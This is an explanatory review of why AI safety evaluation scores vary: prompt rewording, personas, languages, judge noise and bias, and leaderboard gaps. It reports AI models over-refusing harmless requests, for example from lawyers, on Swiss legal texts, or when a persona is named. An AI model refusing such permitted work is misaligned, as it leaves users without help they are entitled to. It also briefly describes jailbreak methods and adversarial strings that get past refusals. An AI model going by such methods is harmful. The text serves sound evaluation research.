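In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) measured how much a model's scores for the same input varied with the wording of the prompt. They reworded the classifier's instructions in 15 ways and left the image and query unchanged. They tested seven models that accept both images and text, using 2,037 images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 image-query pairs from HoliSafe-Bench.

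Each instruction required the model to begin its answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. The score was the probability of U as the first token, counting only U and S. This method involves no random sampling, so the seed does not affect the spread in scores.

The standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. This is large for probabilities, whose standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5. The variation often changed the verdict, which was "unsafe" for scores of at least 0.5.

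Verdicts were wrong more often on inputs whose scores varied more. In the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least, 13% to 40% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 44% to 53% in the tenth whose scores varied most.

Part of this increase is unavoidable, because when the 15 verdicts on an input disagree, either the majority or the minority must be wrong. In the tenth of inputs with the largest spread, the minority averaged 34% to 41% of verdicts, so the error rate had to be at least that high.

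Errors were also common where the verdicts agreed. In the tenth of UnsafeBench inputs with the smallest spread, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the same verdict with all 15 instructions on almost every input, and about a quarter of these verdicts were wrong.

The 15 instructions came in three formats of five each. The first allowed only the label, the second also allowed a short explanation, and the third allowed an explanation in a set layout. Differences between paraphrases within a format accounted for 87% of the variance between instructions, and differences between the format averages accounted for the other 13%. With only five instructions per format, about 14% of the variance would fall between formats by chance, so these figures give no sign that the format mattered.

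Wording also had a large effect on some overall error rates. On 8,109 other images from UnsafeBench, Gemma 3 12B gave the wrong verdict 51.5% of the time with one instruction, compared with a median of 28.8% across instructions. Averaging the 15 scores for each input gave a better probability estimate than the best single instruction in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

Weng and colleagues also cite a result from *Safety-Flag*, Hu's test of text classifiers. Paraphrasing the moderation policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 points, although the errors still leaned in the same direction in 11 of 12 model-benchmark pairs. When Hu changed only the seed, the standard deviation of the error rate was at most 1.2 points. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a small spread across seeds doesn't show that a classifier is robust to rewording. Judge models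 also follow written instructions, so the labels in a safety test can depend on wording too.

### Answer formats and personas

Changing the prompt can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied such false refusals in 16 open models. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another and rate how polite or offensive a text is. The prompts asked how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a woman, would answer. The study used 15 of these personas and nine versions of each question (three phrasings in each of three answer formats), all at temperature 0.

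The choice of model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the version of the question. On the offensiveness task, Qwen2.5 32B refused none of the prompts and Llama 2 13B refused 87%.

The version of the question came last in this ranking, but it mattered a great deal for some models. The table compares the refusal rate on the offensiveness task when the prompt allowed a free answer with the average over all three formats:

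| Model | Free answer | All three formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 32B | 52% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74% | 87% |

For the first two models, the average is almost exactly a third of the rate for free answers, so nearly all of their refusals came from that format. But Llama 2 refused less often when it could answer freely. When researchers pool all the models, opposite effects like these partly cancel, and models that never refuse show no difference between formats.

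Format probably mattered more here than in the study of image classifiers because those classifiers always had to begin with a verdict. The model could decline in a free answer, but the other two formats required a label, so switching formats changed the task as well as the wording.

The personas test whether models treat social groups evenly. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the prompt named a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. A developer might reasonably want a model not to speak for a social group, but a consistent policy would apply to every group. Most of the difference came from a few models, especially older Llama models. Adding a persona also raised refusals overall. Qwen1.5 32B refused none of the offensiveness prompts without a persona and 17% with one.

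### Lawyers get more refusals

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested what happens when users state their profession. They gave four small models 1,000 harmless requests on topics such as violence and illegal acts, with and without an opening sentence about the user's job. The temperature was again 0. These are the refusal rates in English:

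| Model | No job stated | Defense lawyer | Counsel at a supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The increases for the first three models were statistically significant in paired tests. Kucherenko and colleagues describe 2- to 20-fold increases, but over all topics in English, these models' refusal rates rose only 1.4- to 2.6-fold. Their largest overall increase was in French, where Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 25.1% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. In German, it rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%.

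The effect also appeared with real legal texts. The researchers asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama refused 19% of the paragraphs without the supreme court sentence and 69% with it.

The test was repeated with paraphrased opening sentences on 200 English requests about sexual topics, to check that the effect did not depend on the exact wording. Llama's refusal counts changed by one for each profession. Apertus refused 34 requests with the original lawyer sentence and 57 with the paraphrase, and its count for the supreme court sentence rose from 29 to 55. Gemma's supreme court counts were 43 and 34. All of these counts were well above those without an opening sentence, so the paraphrased sentences also increased refusals.

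The size of the effect was much less robust. For Apertus, paraphrasing the supreme court sentence changed the refusal rate by 13 points, about twice as much as adding the original sentence did across all topics. This check covered only one category and one paraphrase of each sentence.

As with repeated runs, similar totals can also hide changes in individual decisions, so Llama's nearly equal counts could come from different requests.

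### The same statements in other languages and places

Translation is another form of rewording, and it affects whether speakers of different languages get the same treatment. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 responses from 15 models to sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They counted both refusals and evasive or incomplete answers as moderated. The second group includes replies that dispute a hateful statement, so a moderated response can still be helpful.

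The moderation rate varied widely by category:

| Category | Share of responses moderated |
|---|---|
| Generally unsafe | 70.0% |
| Hate speech | 52.8% |
| Sexuality | 42.5% |
| Politics | 17.1% |
| Religion | 13.3% |

A policy can reasonably treat a question about bombs differently from one about religion, so this 57-point range is not evidence of inconsistency.

The differences between languages were smaller but harder to justify. Moderation rates ranged from 22.4% in Portuguese to 33.8% in Zulu for translations of the same statements. Native speakers checked the machine translations and made only minor edits, so changes in meaning are less likely to explain the gap.

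German and Zulu also differed in the kind of moderation. Evasive or incomplete answers made up 14.3% of responses in German and 24.9% in Zulu, but German had the highest refusal rate of any language, at 13.3%, so the two languages' overall moderation rates differed by only about 6 points. That figure assumes that the classifiers detect evasive answers equally well in both languages.

Lipphardt and colleagues also sent the prompts through connections in 12 countries. Russia had the highest average moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with 29.8% overall. But only three of the eight online models were available there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest moderation rate of all the models. OpenAI's models were unavailable, including GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. The Russian average may therefore reflect which models users can reach rather than how any one model treats users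 there.

A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of responses to political statements about Germany when the connection was in India, about 35% when it was in Germany and about 29% when it was in Brazil. The researchers did not repeat the prompts, but each rate comes from roughly 240 responses, so random sampling would give it a standard deviation of at most about 3 points, far too little to explain the gap of more than 20 points between India and Brazil. Some of the gap may come from the choice of statements, because the researchers drew half of them at random and the draws may have differed between countries.

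## Variation added by the judge and the test setup

A judge labels every response that goes into a safety score, so its mistakes can change the score. Some judges give the same text different labels on different readings, which shows up as spread between runs. Others make the same mistake every time, which can shift the score without adding to that spread.

### Judge noise and judge bias

Suppose a model never changes its response to a prompt. On 400 harmful requests it gives 360 safe responses and 40 unsafe ones, so its true score is 90% and its true seed spread is zero. Four different judges could produce these results:

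| Judge | Measured score | Seed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 90% | 0 points |
| Has a 5% chance of mislabeling each response on every reading | 86% | 1.1 points |
| Always mislabels the same 5% of safe and 5% of unsafe responses | 86% | 0 points |
| Always passes the same half of the unsafe responses | 95% | 0 points |

The second and third judges make the same number of mistakes on average and arrive at the same wrong score. The seed standard error reflects only the second judge's mistakes, because the third judge's constant bias moves every run by the same amount. More runs would bring the second judge's average closer to 86%, not the correct 90%.

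Let f be the chance that a judge labels a safe response unsafe, and g the chance that it labels an unsafe response safe. A prompt with a true safe rate of p then has a measured safe rate of

r = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If the judge's errors are random each time it reads a response, r replaces p in the formula for seed variance. Errors at equal rates in both directions push r toward 50%, which raises the spread, but one-sided errors can lower the spread. Model A from the second section has a 90% safe rate on every prompt and a seed standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the judge marked half of the unsafe responses as safe, the model's score would rise to 95% and its standard deviation would fall to 1.1 points, so it would look safer and steadier than it is.

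Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to identical texts. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured this kind of noise in a judge that rated sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. But the responses came from only three widely separated levels, and noise of this size could still reverse the order of two similar models.

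Testers may not know which temperature their judge uses. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code did not set a temperature for the judge, so the provider applied its default of 1. Borderline items switched between pass and fail in identical runs, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50% over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still flipped even when the software could pick only the most likely token. Testers who use Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 as a judge can't set the temperature to 0, because those models no longer support the temperature setting.

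Seven borderline items cannot show how often a judge changes its verdict across a whole benchmark. If they were the only unstable items among 400, and each had an even chance of passing, the score's standard deviation across seeds would be only 0.3 points. Such items matter more when a developer uses a single pass/fail verdict to decide whether to release a model.

Other judges have little noise but a strong bias. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models which of two responses was safer. When they repeated the test, most judges hardly changed their answers, and the other three changed 3.1–5.7% of them. The researchers also asked each judge to compare a response with the same response preceded by an apology. In one example, the apology precedes ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The right answer was always a tie, but Claude 3 Haiku, one of the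 steady judges, preferred the apologetic version by a net 67 percentage points, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred it by 97. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so apologies may influence current ones less.

### Twelve versions of the judge's instructions

A judge's instructions can also introduce a constant bias. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labeled the same responses under twelve versions of its instructions, always at temperature 0. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. They differed in whether they asked the judge to check each claim separately or give an overall verdict, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

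| Model | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

A tester who used only the instructions that gave DeepSeek a rate of 13.3% would not know that other wordings gave rates almost three times as high. At 13.3%, the standard deviation across seeds on 400 prompts is at most 1.7 points, far less than the 24-point range across wordings.

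Most of the variation came from small changes in wording. The models' rates varied by an average of 13.4 points across all twelve versions, and the largest range among the three wordings of a single combination still averaged 10.8 points. The judge was unusually strict with DeepSeek under one set of wordings, which called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" in the versions with an expert role.

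Copyright requests caused much of this variation, and they were also the least stable category in Larsen's repeated tests. Their harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve versions, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Because they make up a quarter of the benchmark, this range alone could move the average score by about 10 points. Xinran Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful.

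The ranking of the models was more stable than their scores. The average *Kendall's tau*, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.89 across pairs of instructions. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Six models form 15 pairs, so switching instructions reversed slightly less than one pair on average. DeepSeek ranked as the least safe model under all twelve versions.

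Models in the middle of the ranking changed places more often. GLM-5's harmful-response rate was 7.2 points higher than Claude Sonnet's with one version of the instructions and 1.8 points lower with another. In 83.6% of bootstrap samples of the requests, the order of these two models was not the same under all twelve versions. A sample counts toward that figure even if only one version reverses the order, so it does not mean that a random change of wording usually does.

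The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which instructions are most accurate. It also uses one benchmark and mainly one judge, which was one of the six models tested.

### Judges that agree on the wrong label

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. The researchers used five methods to get harmful responses from four open models. One method sent plain requests repeatedly, and others altered the request to get past the model's refusals. A first judge selected the responses that looked harmful, and people labeled 6,642 of these and considered 5,205 (78%) harmless. Four other judges then labeled a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance.

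The sample leaves out every response that the first judge considered safe, including most plain refusals, which are much easier to recognize. Judges therefore don't necessarily mislabel half of all responses. The human raters also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the information was wrong or useless, so part of the disagreement may be about the definition of harm.

Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. Repeating such a test or averaging these judges' scores would give a narrow error bar around the wrong score.

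If a judge flags the same 40 of 400 responses in every run, the measured harmful-response rate is 10%, with a seed standard error of zero. If only 22% of the flagged responses are harmful, as in this sample, that is about 9 responses. The true rate is then about 2.2%, plus any harmful responses the judge missed.

More attempts can even increase the effect of judge errors. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one of many responses. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses at random, a model that never responds harmfully would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. One of the five attack methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The same problem affects pass^k, the chance that all k responses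 are safe. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would have a pass^20 of only 82%.

### Dividing the variance among its sources

*Variance decomposition* estimates how much each part of a test contributes to the differences between scores. *When No Benchmark Exists* applies it to SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models when there is no suitable benchmark. SimpleAudit uses one model, the *auditor*, to play the user in a conversation with the model under test, the *target*. A judge then rates the conversation on a scale from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool averages the ratings over all scenarios and converts the average to a score from 0 to 100.

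The researchers first ran many combinations of target, auditor and judge, ten times each. The targets were Qwen3.5 models in three sizes, each in a normal version and a version with its refusal behavior removed. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models at least as large as the target.

They then fitted the scores with a simple sum:

score = overall average + target effect + auditor effect + judge effect + remainder

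The remainder contains random variation and anything else that the three effects don't explain. To measure a component's contribution, the researchers calculated how much the sum of the squared remainders grows when the component is left out of the fit. This increase is the component's sum of squares, SS. Its *partial eta-squared* is

η² = SS(component) / [SS(component) + SS(remainder)]

The results were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. They add up to more than 1 because the denominator for each value leaves out the other two components. If the sum of squares for the remainder is set to 1, the others are about 1.07 for the target, 0.40 for the auditor and 0.33 for the judge. The shares of the total are then 38% for the target, 14% for the auditor, 12% for the judge and 36% for the remainder. These shares are approximate because the researchers did not run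 every combination.

The target therefore mattered most, but half of the targets had lost their refusal behavior, so the targets differed from each other more than ordinary models would. For the normal versions alone, the values were 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. The target's confidence interval then slightly overlapped the auditor's.

All these results come from a single Norwegian pack of eight scenarios, and a different pack could give different shares, or even a different order of models. Estimating this effect would have required many more packs and runs than the researchers had the resources for.

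In the first section, the normal models' typical distance from their ten-run average fell from 8.3 points for a single run to 0.9 for an average of nine. This ninefold drop follows from arithmetic, because leaving one run out of ten moves the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it. If the runs are independent, a new set of ten would typically land about 2.8 points from the long-run average, rather than 0.9.

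Scores for the models without refusal behavior settled sooner, to within 2 points after three runs, because they were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to vary. The less safe models therefore had steadier scores, as Gemma did in Larsen's tests.

Messing found a larger role for judges in his analysis of 141 responses from AILuminate. Overall differences in strictness between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The general effect of the instructions' wording accounted for less than 0.5%, which seems to conflict with Xinran Zhang's result. But another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. In a test with a single judge, this 12.4% would look like an effect of wording alone.

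Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating every label eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In his safety and ideology tests, standard errors that accounted for all these sources of variation were two to three times as large as the usual standard errors.

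Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, show why more runs do so little to reduce this error. They write the variance of a model's average score as

variance = S/n + G/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (T − K)/(T − 1)

Here n is the number of questions, m the number of responses per question, and K the number of judges drawn from a panel of T. S is the variance between questions, G the variance between responses to the same question, J the variance in strictness between judges, and R the remaining noise. The last term contains neither n nor m, so adding questions or responses does not reduce it. It disappears only when the whole panel judges the responses.

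Five models answered MT-Bench, a set of 80 general conversation questions, and the same five models rated the answers from 1 to 10. With one judge and one response per question, differences between judges caused more than 94% of the variance in every model's score. For GPT-5.2, the standard error from all sources was 0.60 points, but scores from repeated runs with the same judge would have a standard deviation of at most 0.09. Collecting ten responses per question instead of one would have cut the total variance by only about 2%.

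This 94% is not comparable with SimpleAudit's figures. Zhu and colleagues divide up the uncertainty in one model's score, while SimpleAudit's analysis also includes the differences between models. SimpleAudit's local judges all belong to one model family, whereas the MT-Bench judges come from five developers. MT-Bench also isn't a safety test. The judge was again the largest source of error on MindEval, a test of mental health support that includes safety in its ratings, but four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order.

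### One judge for two models

Some errors cancel when the same judge labels both models' responses. If the judge's error rates f and g are the same for both models, then

measured gap = (1 − f − g) × true gap

A judge that passes half of the unsafe responses and makes no other mistakes would raise scores of 97% and 98% to 98.5% and 99%. The order stays correct, but the gap shrinks by half and becomes harder to detect. If the share of unsafe responses the judge passes and the share of safe responses it fails add up to 100%, the judge does no better than chance and the gap disappears.

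The errors do not cancel if the judge treats the two models differently. In the example from the third section, model X gives 12 unsafe responses to 400 requests and model Y gives 8. If X tends to apologize before complying, the judge might mark 6 of its unsafe responses as safe but none of Y's. X would then score 98.5% and Y 98%, so the less safe model would lead, possibly in every run. A paired comparison cancels the shared difficulty of the prompts but not this bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding apologies to one model's responses could raise its win rate over another model by up to 15 points.

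The MT-Bench scores from Zhu and colleagues contain examples of both cases:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 8.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 8.39 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | 6.09 | −0.47 | 2.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 7.16 | 0.17 | 2.72 |
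| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 5.99 | 0.19 | 2.69 |

Gemini's score varies by almost two points between judges, but four of the five judges score it 0.11 to 0.19 points above GPT-5.2, so most of the difference in strictness cancels out when the two models are compared. The fifth judge, GPT-5.2, ranks itself first. Gemini's lead over Qwen varies more than Gemini's own score does, from zero to 2.72 points. Qwen ties for first place when it is the judge, but comes last in the average of all five judges.

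The twelve sets of judge instructions also affected the models differently. GPT-4.1's harmful-response rate barely changed, so the gap between it and DeepSeek varied almost as much as DeepSeek's rate did. GPT-4.1 was safer under every version, by 10.1 to 32.3 points. GLM-5's and Claude Sonnet's rates tended to rise and fall together, so about half of the variation canceled out in the gap between them.

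Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each one rates an equal share of the responses. Rotation cancels the judges' average differences in strictness, but not a bias they all share. It costs about the same as using one judge if the judges are similarly priced. With five ratings per question on MT-Bench, using a single judge gave a different top-ranked model from the full panel in 51% of simulations, compared with 20% for rotation.

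SimpleAudit argues that most of the variation from the judge cancels in comparisons between targets, but it does not measure how much. Variation from the auditor, the model that plays the user, does not cancel. When GPT-5 was the auditor, it pushed all the normal models to low scores and almost erased the differences between them. An auditor that is too weak puts too little pressure on the models to reveal their failures.

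The researchers also used SimpleAudit to compare two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis led by 14.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 7.0 at 12 billion and 6.0 at 27 billion. These leads were clearly larger than the variation between reruns. But every conversation used the same auditor and judge, so the reruns did not test whether the leads would be the same with a different auditor.

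### The same model on the web and through an API

Two tests of one model may use different software even when the judge and prompts are the same. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists settings that researchers do not standardize and often do not report, such as the template that formats a conversation and *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. These settings stay fixed when only the seed changes, so the spread of scores across seeds does not show their effect.

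Users can also reach the same model through a company's website or its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. The website may add instructions or filters that the API lacks. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT (GPT-5) by both routes, using the same wording each time and collecting one response per route.

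GPT-4o then compared each pair of responses. For each model, it rated the web response as more heavily moderated for 18 of the 100 statements. It rated the API response as more heavily moderated for 9 statements with Gemini and 13 with ChatGPT. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites moderate more strictly, but these counts are weak evidence of this. The exact test from the third section gives p-values of 0.12 for Gemini and 0.47 for ChatGPT.

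The result also depends heavily on the judge. This table shows the share of responses that each one considered moderated:

| Judge | Gemini, API | Gemini, web | ChatGPT, API | ChatGPT, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 55% | 57% | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 84% | 69% | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 81% | 13% | 86% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 89% | 78% | 26% | 86% |

For ChatGPT, the gap between web and API is 2 points with the researchers' labels and 73 with Claude's labels. For Gemini, the classifier's labels reverse the direction of the gap. GPT-4o and Claude both ran at settings meant to give the same labels every time, so rerunning either one would probably have produced almost the same gap.

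The study has only one response per route, so it also cannot separate the effect of the route from ordinary variation between responses. Collecting several responses to each statement by each route would show how much of the difference is chance. Deciding whether the gap is 2 points or 73 would still require a clear definition of moderation and more human labels.

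## Published safety rankings with small gaps

A published ranking usually gives one score per model. A small gap between two scores can come from the choice of prompts, random sampling, the judge or the models themselves, and the ranking alone rarely shows which.

### Two leaders at 0.97 and 0.98

HELM Safety, the set of five tests from the first section, is one of the indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), in which a nonprofit grades AI companies on their safety practices. On November 3, 2025, the Future of Life Institute took these scores from release 1.16.0 of the HELM leaderboard:

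| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
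| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

GPT-5 averages 1.2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 across the five component scores, and the whole lead comes from HarmBench, where GPT-5 scored 6 points higher. The differences on the other four tests cancel out, because the two models tie on SimpleSafetyTests, Claude leads by 2 points on BBQ, and GPT-5 leads by 1 point on each of the remaining two.

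The 6-point gap on HarmBench is probably not due to chance. The next release, 1.17.0, has 400 HarmBench requests, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. If release 1.16.0 had the same number, the standard error of the gap is at most about 1.5 points. GPT-5 therefore probably does better on requests like HarmBench's, but nothing in the table suggests that it is safer in general.

The judges may also have contributed to the gap. Six points is 24 of 400 requests, and a quarter of HarmBench's requests are copyright requests. In Xinran Zhang's study, the labels for copyright requests depended most on the judge's instructions.

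On SimpleSafetyTests, which has only 100 prompts, six more unsafe responses would be enough to lower a model's average by the same 1.2 points.

### Similar safety or an easy test

HarmBench also accounts for most of the gap between first and last place. GPT-5's average is 14.4 points above Grok-4's, and 11.6 of those points come from HarmBench. Without HarmBench, all six models would average between 94.8% and 98.3%.

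The narrow band on HELM Safety is mostly a result of tests that are too easy to separate the models, rather than a sign that the models are about equally safe. A second table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives the same six models' scores on HELM AIR, a harder test that covers risks named in regulations and company policies. These scores range from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.93 for GPT-5, almost four times the range on HELM Safety, and the models come in the same order.

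The answer is less clear for the two leaders, because they are also close on HELM AIR, at 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.90 for Claude. But these scores are averages, and the gaps are larger for some types of risk. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on system and operational risks, compared with 0.81 for Claude, while Claude scored 0.88 on content safety, compared with 0.83 for GPT-5.

Kaiyom and colleagues warned of "potential saturation" when they introduced HELM Safety. They also tested nine models on a harder version of HarmBench, which added strings of characters that an automated search had found to make models comply. Scores fell by an average of 25.9%, and some models changed rank. On the plain requests, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.849, a gap about the same size as GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the added strings, Claude 3 Haiku fell behind, scoring 0.625 to GPT-4o mini's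 0.765.

Release 1.17.0 covers 81 models and still sends the HarmBench requests without such attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab lists HarmBench as saturated, along with three of the other component tests (Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest). The label is surprising for HarmBench because the scores of six models in the previous release ranged from 0.40 to 0.98.

Newer models will not appear in the ranking. HELM's developers put the project into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out adding new evaluations to the leaderboards.

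The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, still uses HELM Safety as one of nine indicators of current harms. Seven experts graded each company in six areas and chose their own weights for the indicators, so a one-point lead on HELM Safety has no fixed effect on a grade. In the area that includes HELM Safety, Anthropic received a B− and OpenAI a C.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai has an overall score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud has 0.87, on a scale up to 4.3. If all seven experts graded every area and the areas count equally, a company's score would rise by about 0.007 if one expert raised one grade by a single step. Two such changes would be about enough to reverse the order. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot calculate how much the experts disagreed.

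### A 34-point gap and no significant pair

A wide gap can also fail to reach significance if the analysis measures the wrong kind of spread. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested the models with Aymara AI, a tool that writes test prompts from a safety policy and judges the responses. The study generated 25 prompts for each of ten domains, such as misinformation and self-harm, and dropped 24 prompts that the judge had labeled inconsistently. Each model gave one response to each prompt.

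Average scores ranged from 52.4% for Command R to 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An *analysis of variance*, which compares the differences between models with the variation within each model's results, gave an overall p-value of 0.04. But after a correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly.

The correction is necessary because 20 models form 190 pairs. If all the models were equally safe and a tester checked every pair at the 5% level, an average of nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. Contreras used *Tukey's test*, which counts a gap as significant only if it is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores in 95% of tables of equally safe models. With his data, a gap had to exceed about 41 points to be significant, and the largest was 34.

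The threshold is so high because the analysis treats differences between domains as noise. The standard deviations, from 19 to 34 points, measure how much each model's score varies across the ten domains, not between seeds. Most of this variation arises because some domains are harder for all the models. The average score was 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, where the best model reached 45.5%. Treating these differences as noise is like comparing two models without pairing their results by prompt.

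Contreras also tested whether scores differ between domains, and his two results are enough to redo the analysis. The models account for about 15% of the total variation, the domains for 64% and the remainder for 21%. Dividing each amount by its *degrees of freedom* (roughly, the number of independent values behind it) gives the test statistic F:

F = (15/19) / (21/171) ≈ 6.4

The published analysis, which counts differences between domains as noise, gave F = 1.68. With F = 6.4, the overall p-value is far below 0.001, and Tukey's test requires a gap of only about 21 points for significance. The six models that scored 83% to 86% then differ significantly from the three that scored 52% to 61%.

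Even this analysis treats the ten domains as a sample of all the domains someone might test. For a claim about these ten alone, the standard error of the gap between first and last place is only about 3 points.

Contreras attributes the lack of significant differences between pairs of models to having only ten scores per model, and he expects a larger test to reveal real differences. His data already show some, but not among the top five models, which scored between 85.3% and 86.2%, a difference of about two of the 226 remaining prompts.

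### The winner's curse

Comparing many models also inflates the top score. Suppose 20 models take a 400-prompt test, and each has a 97% chance of responding safely to any prompt. If their failures are independent, the highest score will average about 98.5% and the lowest about 95.3%. On a new set of prompts, the top-scoring model would probably fall back to around 97%.

Each model's score is correct on average, but the model in first place is likely to have been lucky, a bias called the *winner's curse*. The effect is smaller when models tend to fail on the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts then raises all the scores together. Running more seeds reduces only the luck that comes from sampling the responses.

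*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the bias on 14 benchmarks. Most measure capabilities such as fixing software bugs or following instructions, and none tests safety, but the same kind of luck affects any ranking based on a limited set of prompts.

Their method draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, with repetition, and ranks the models again on that sample. The winner's score on the sample is usually higher than its score on the full benchmark. The researchers average this difference over 5,000 samples and scale it down to the size of the full test:

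bias of the top score = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the sample − its score on all N tasks)

Here m is the number of tasks in each sample, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500. If the samples were as large as the full benchmark, small gaps in the observed scores would count as real. Smaller samples are noisier, so closely matched models can swap ranks more often.

These are some of the results:

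| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
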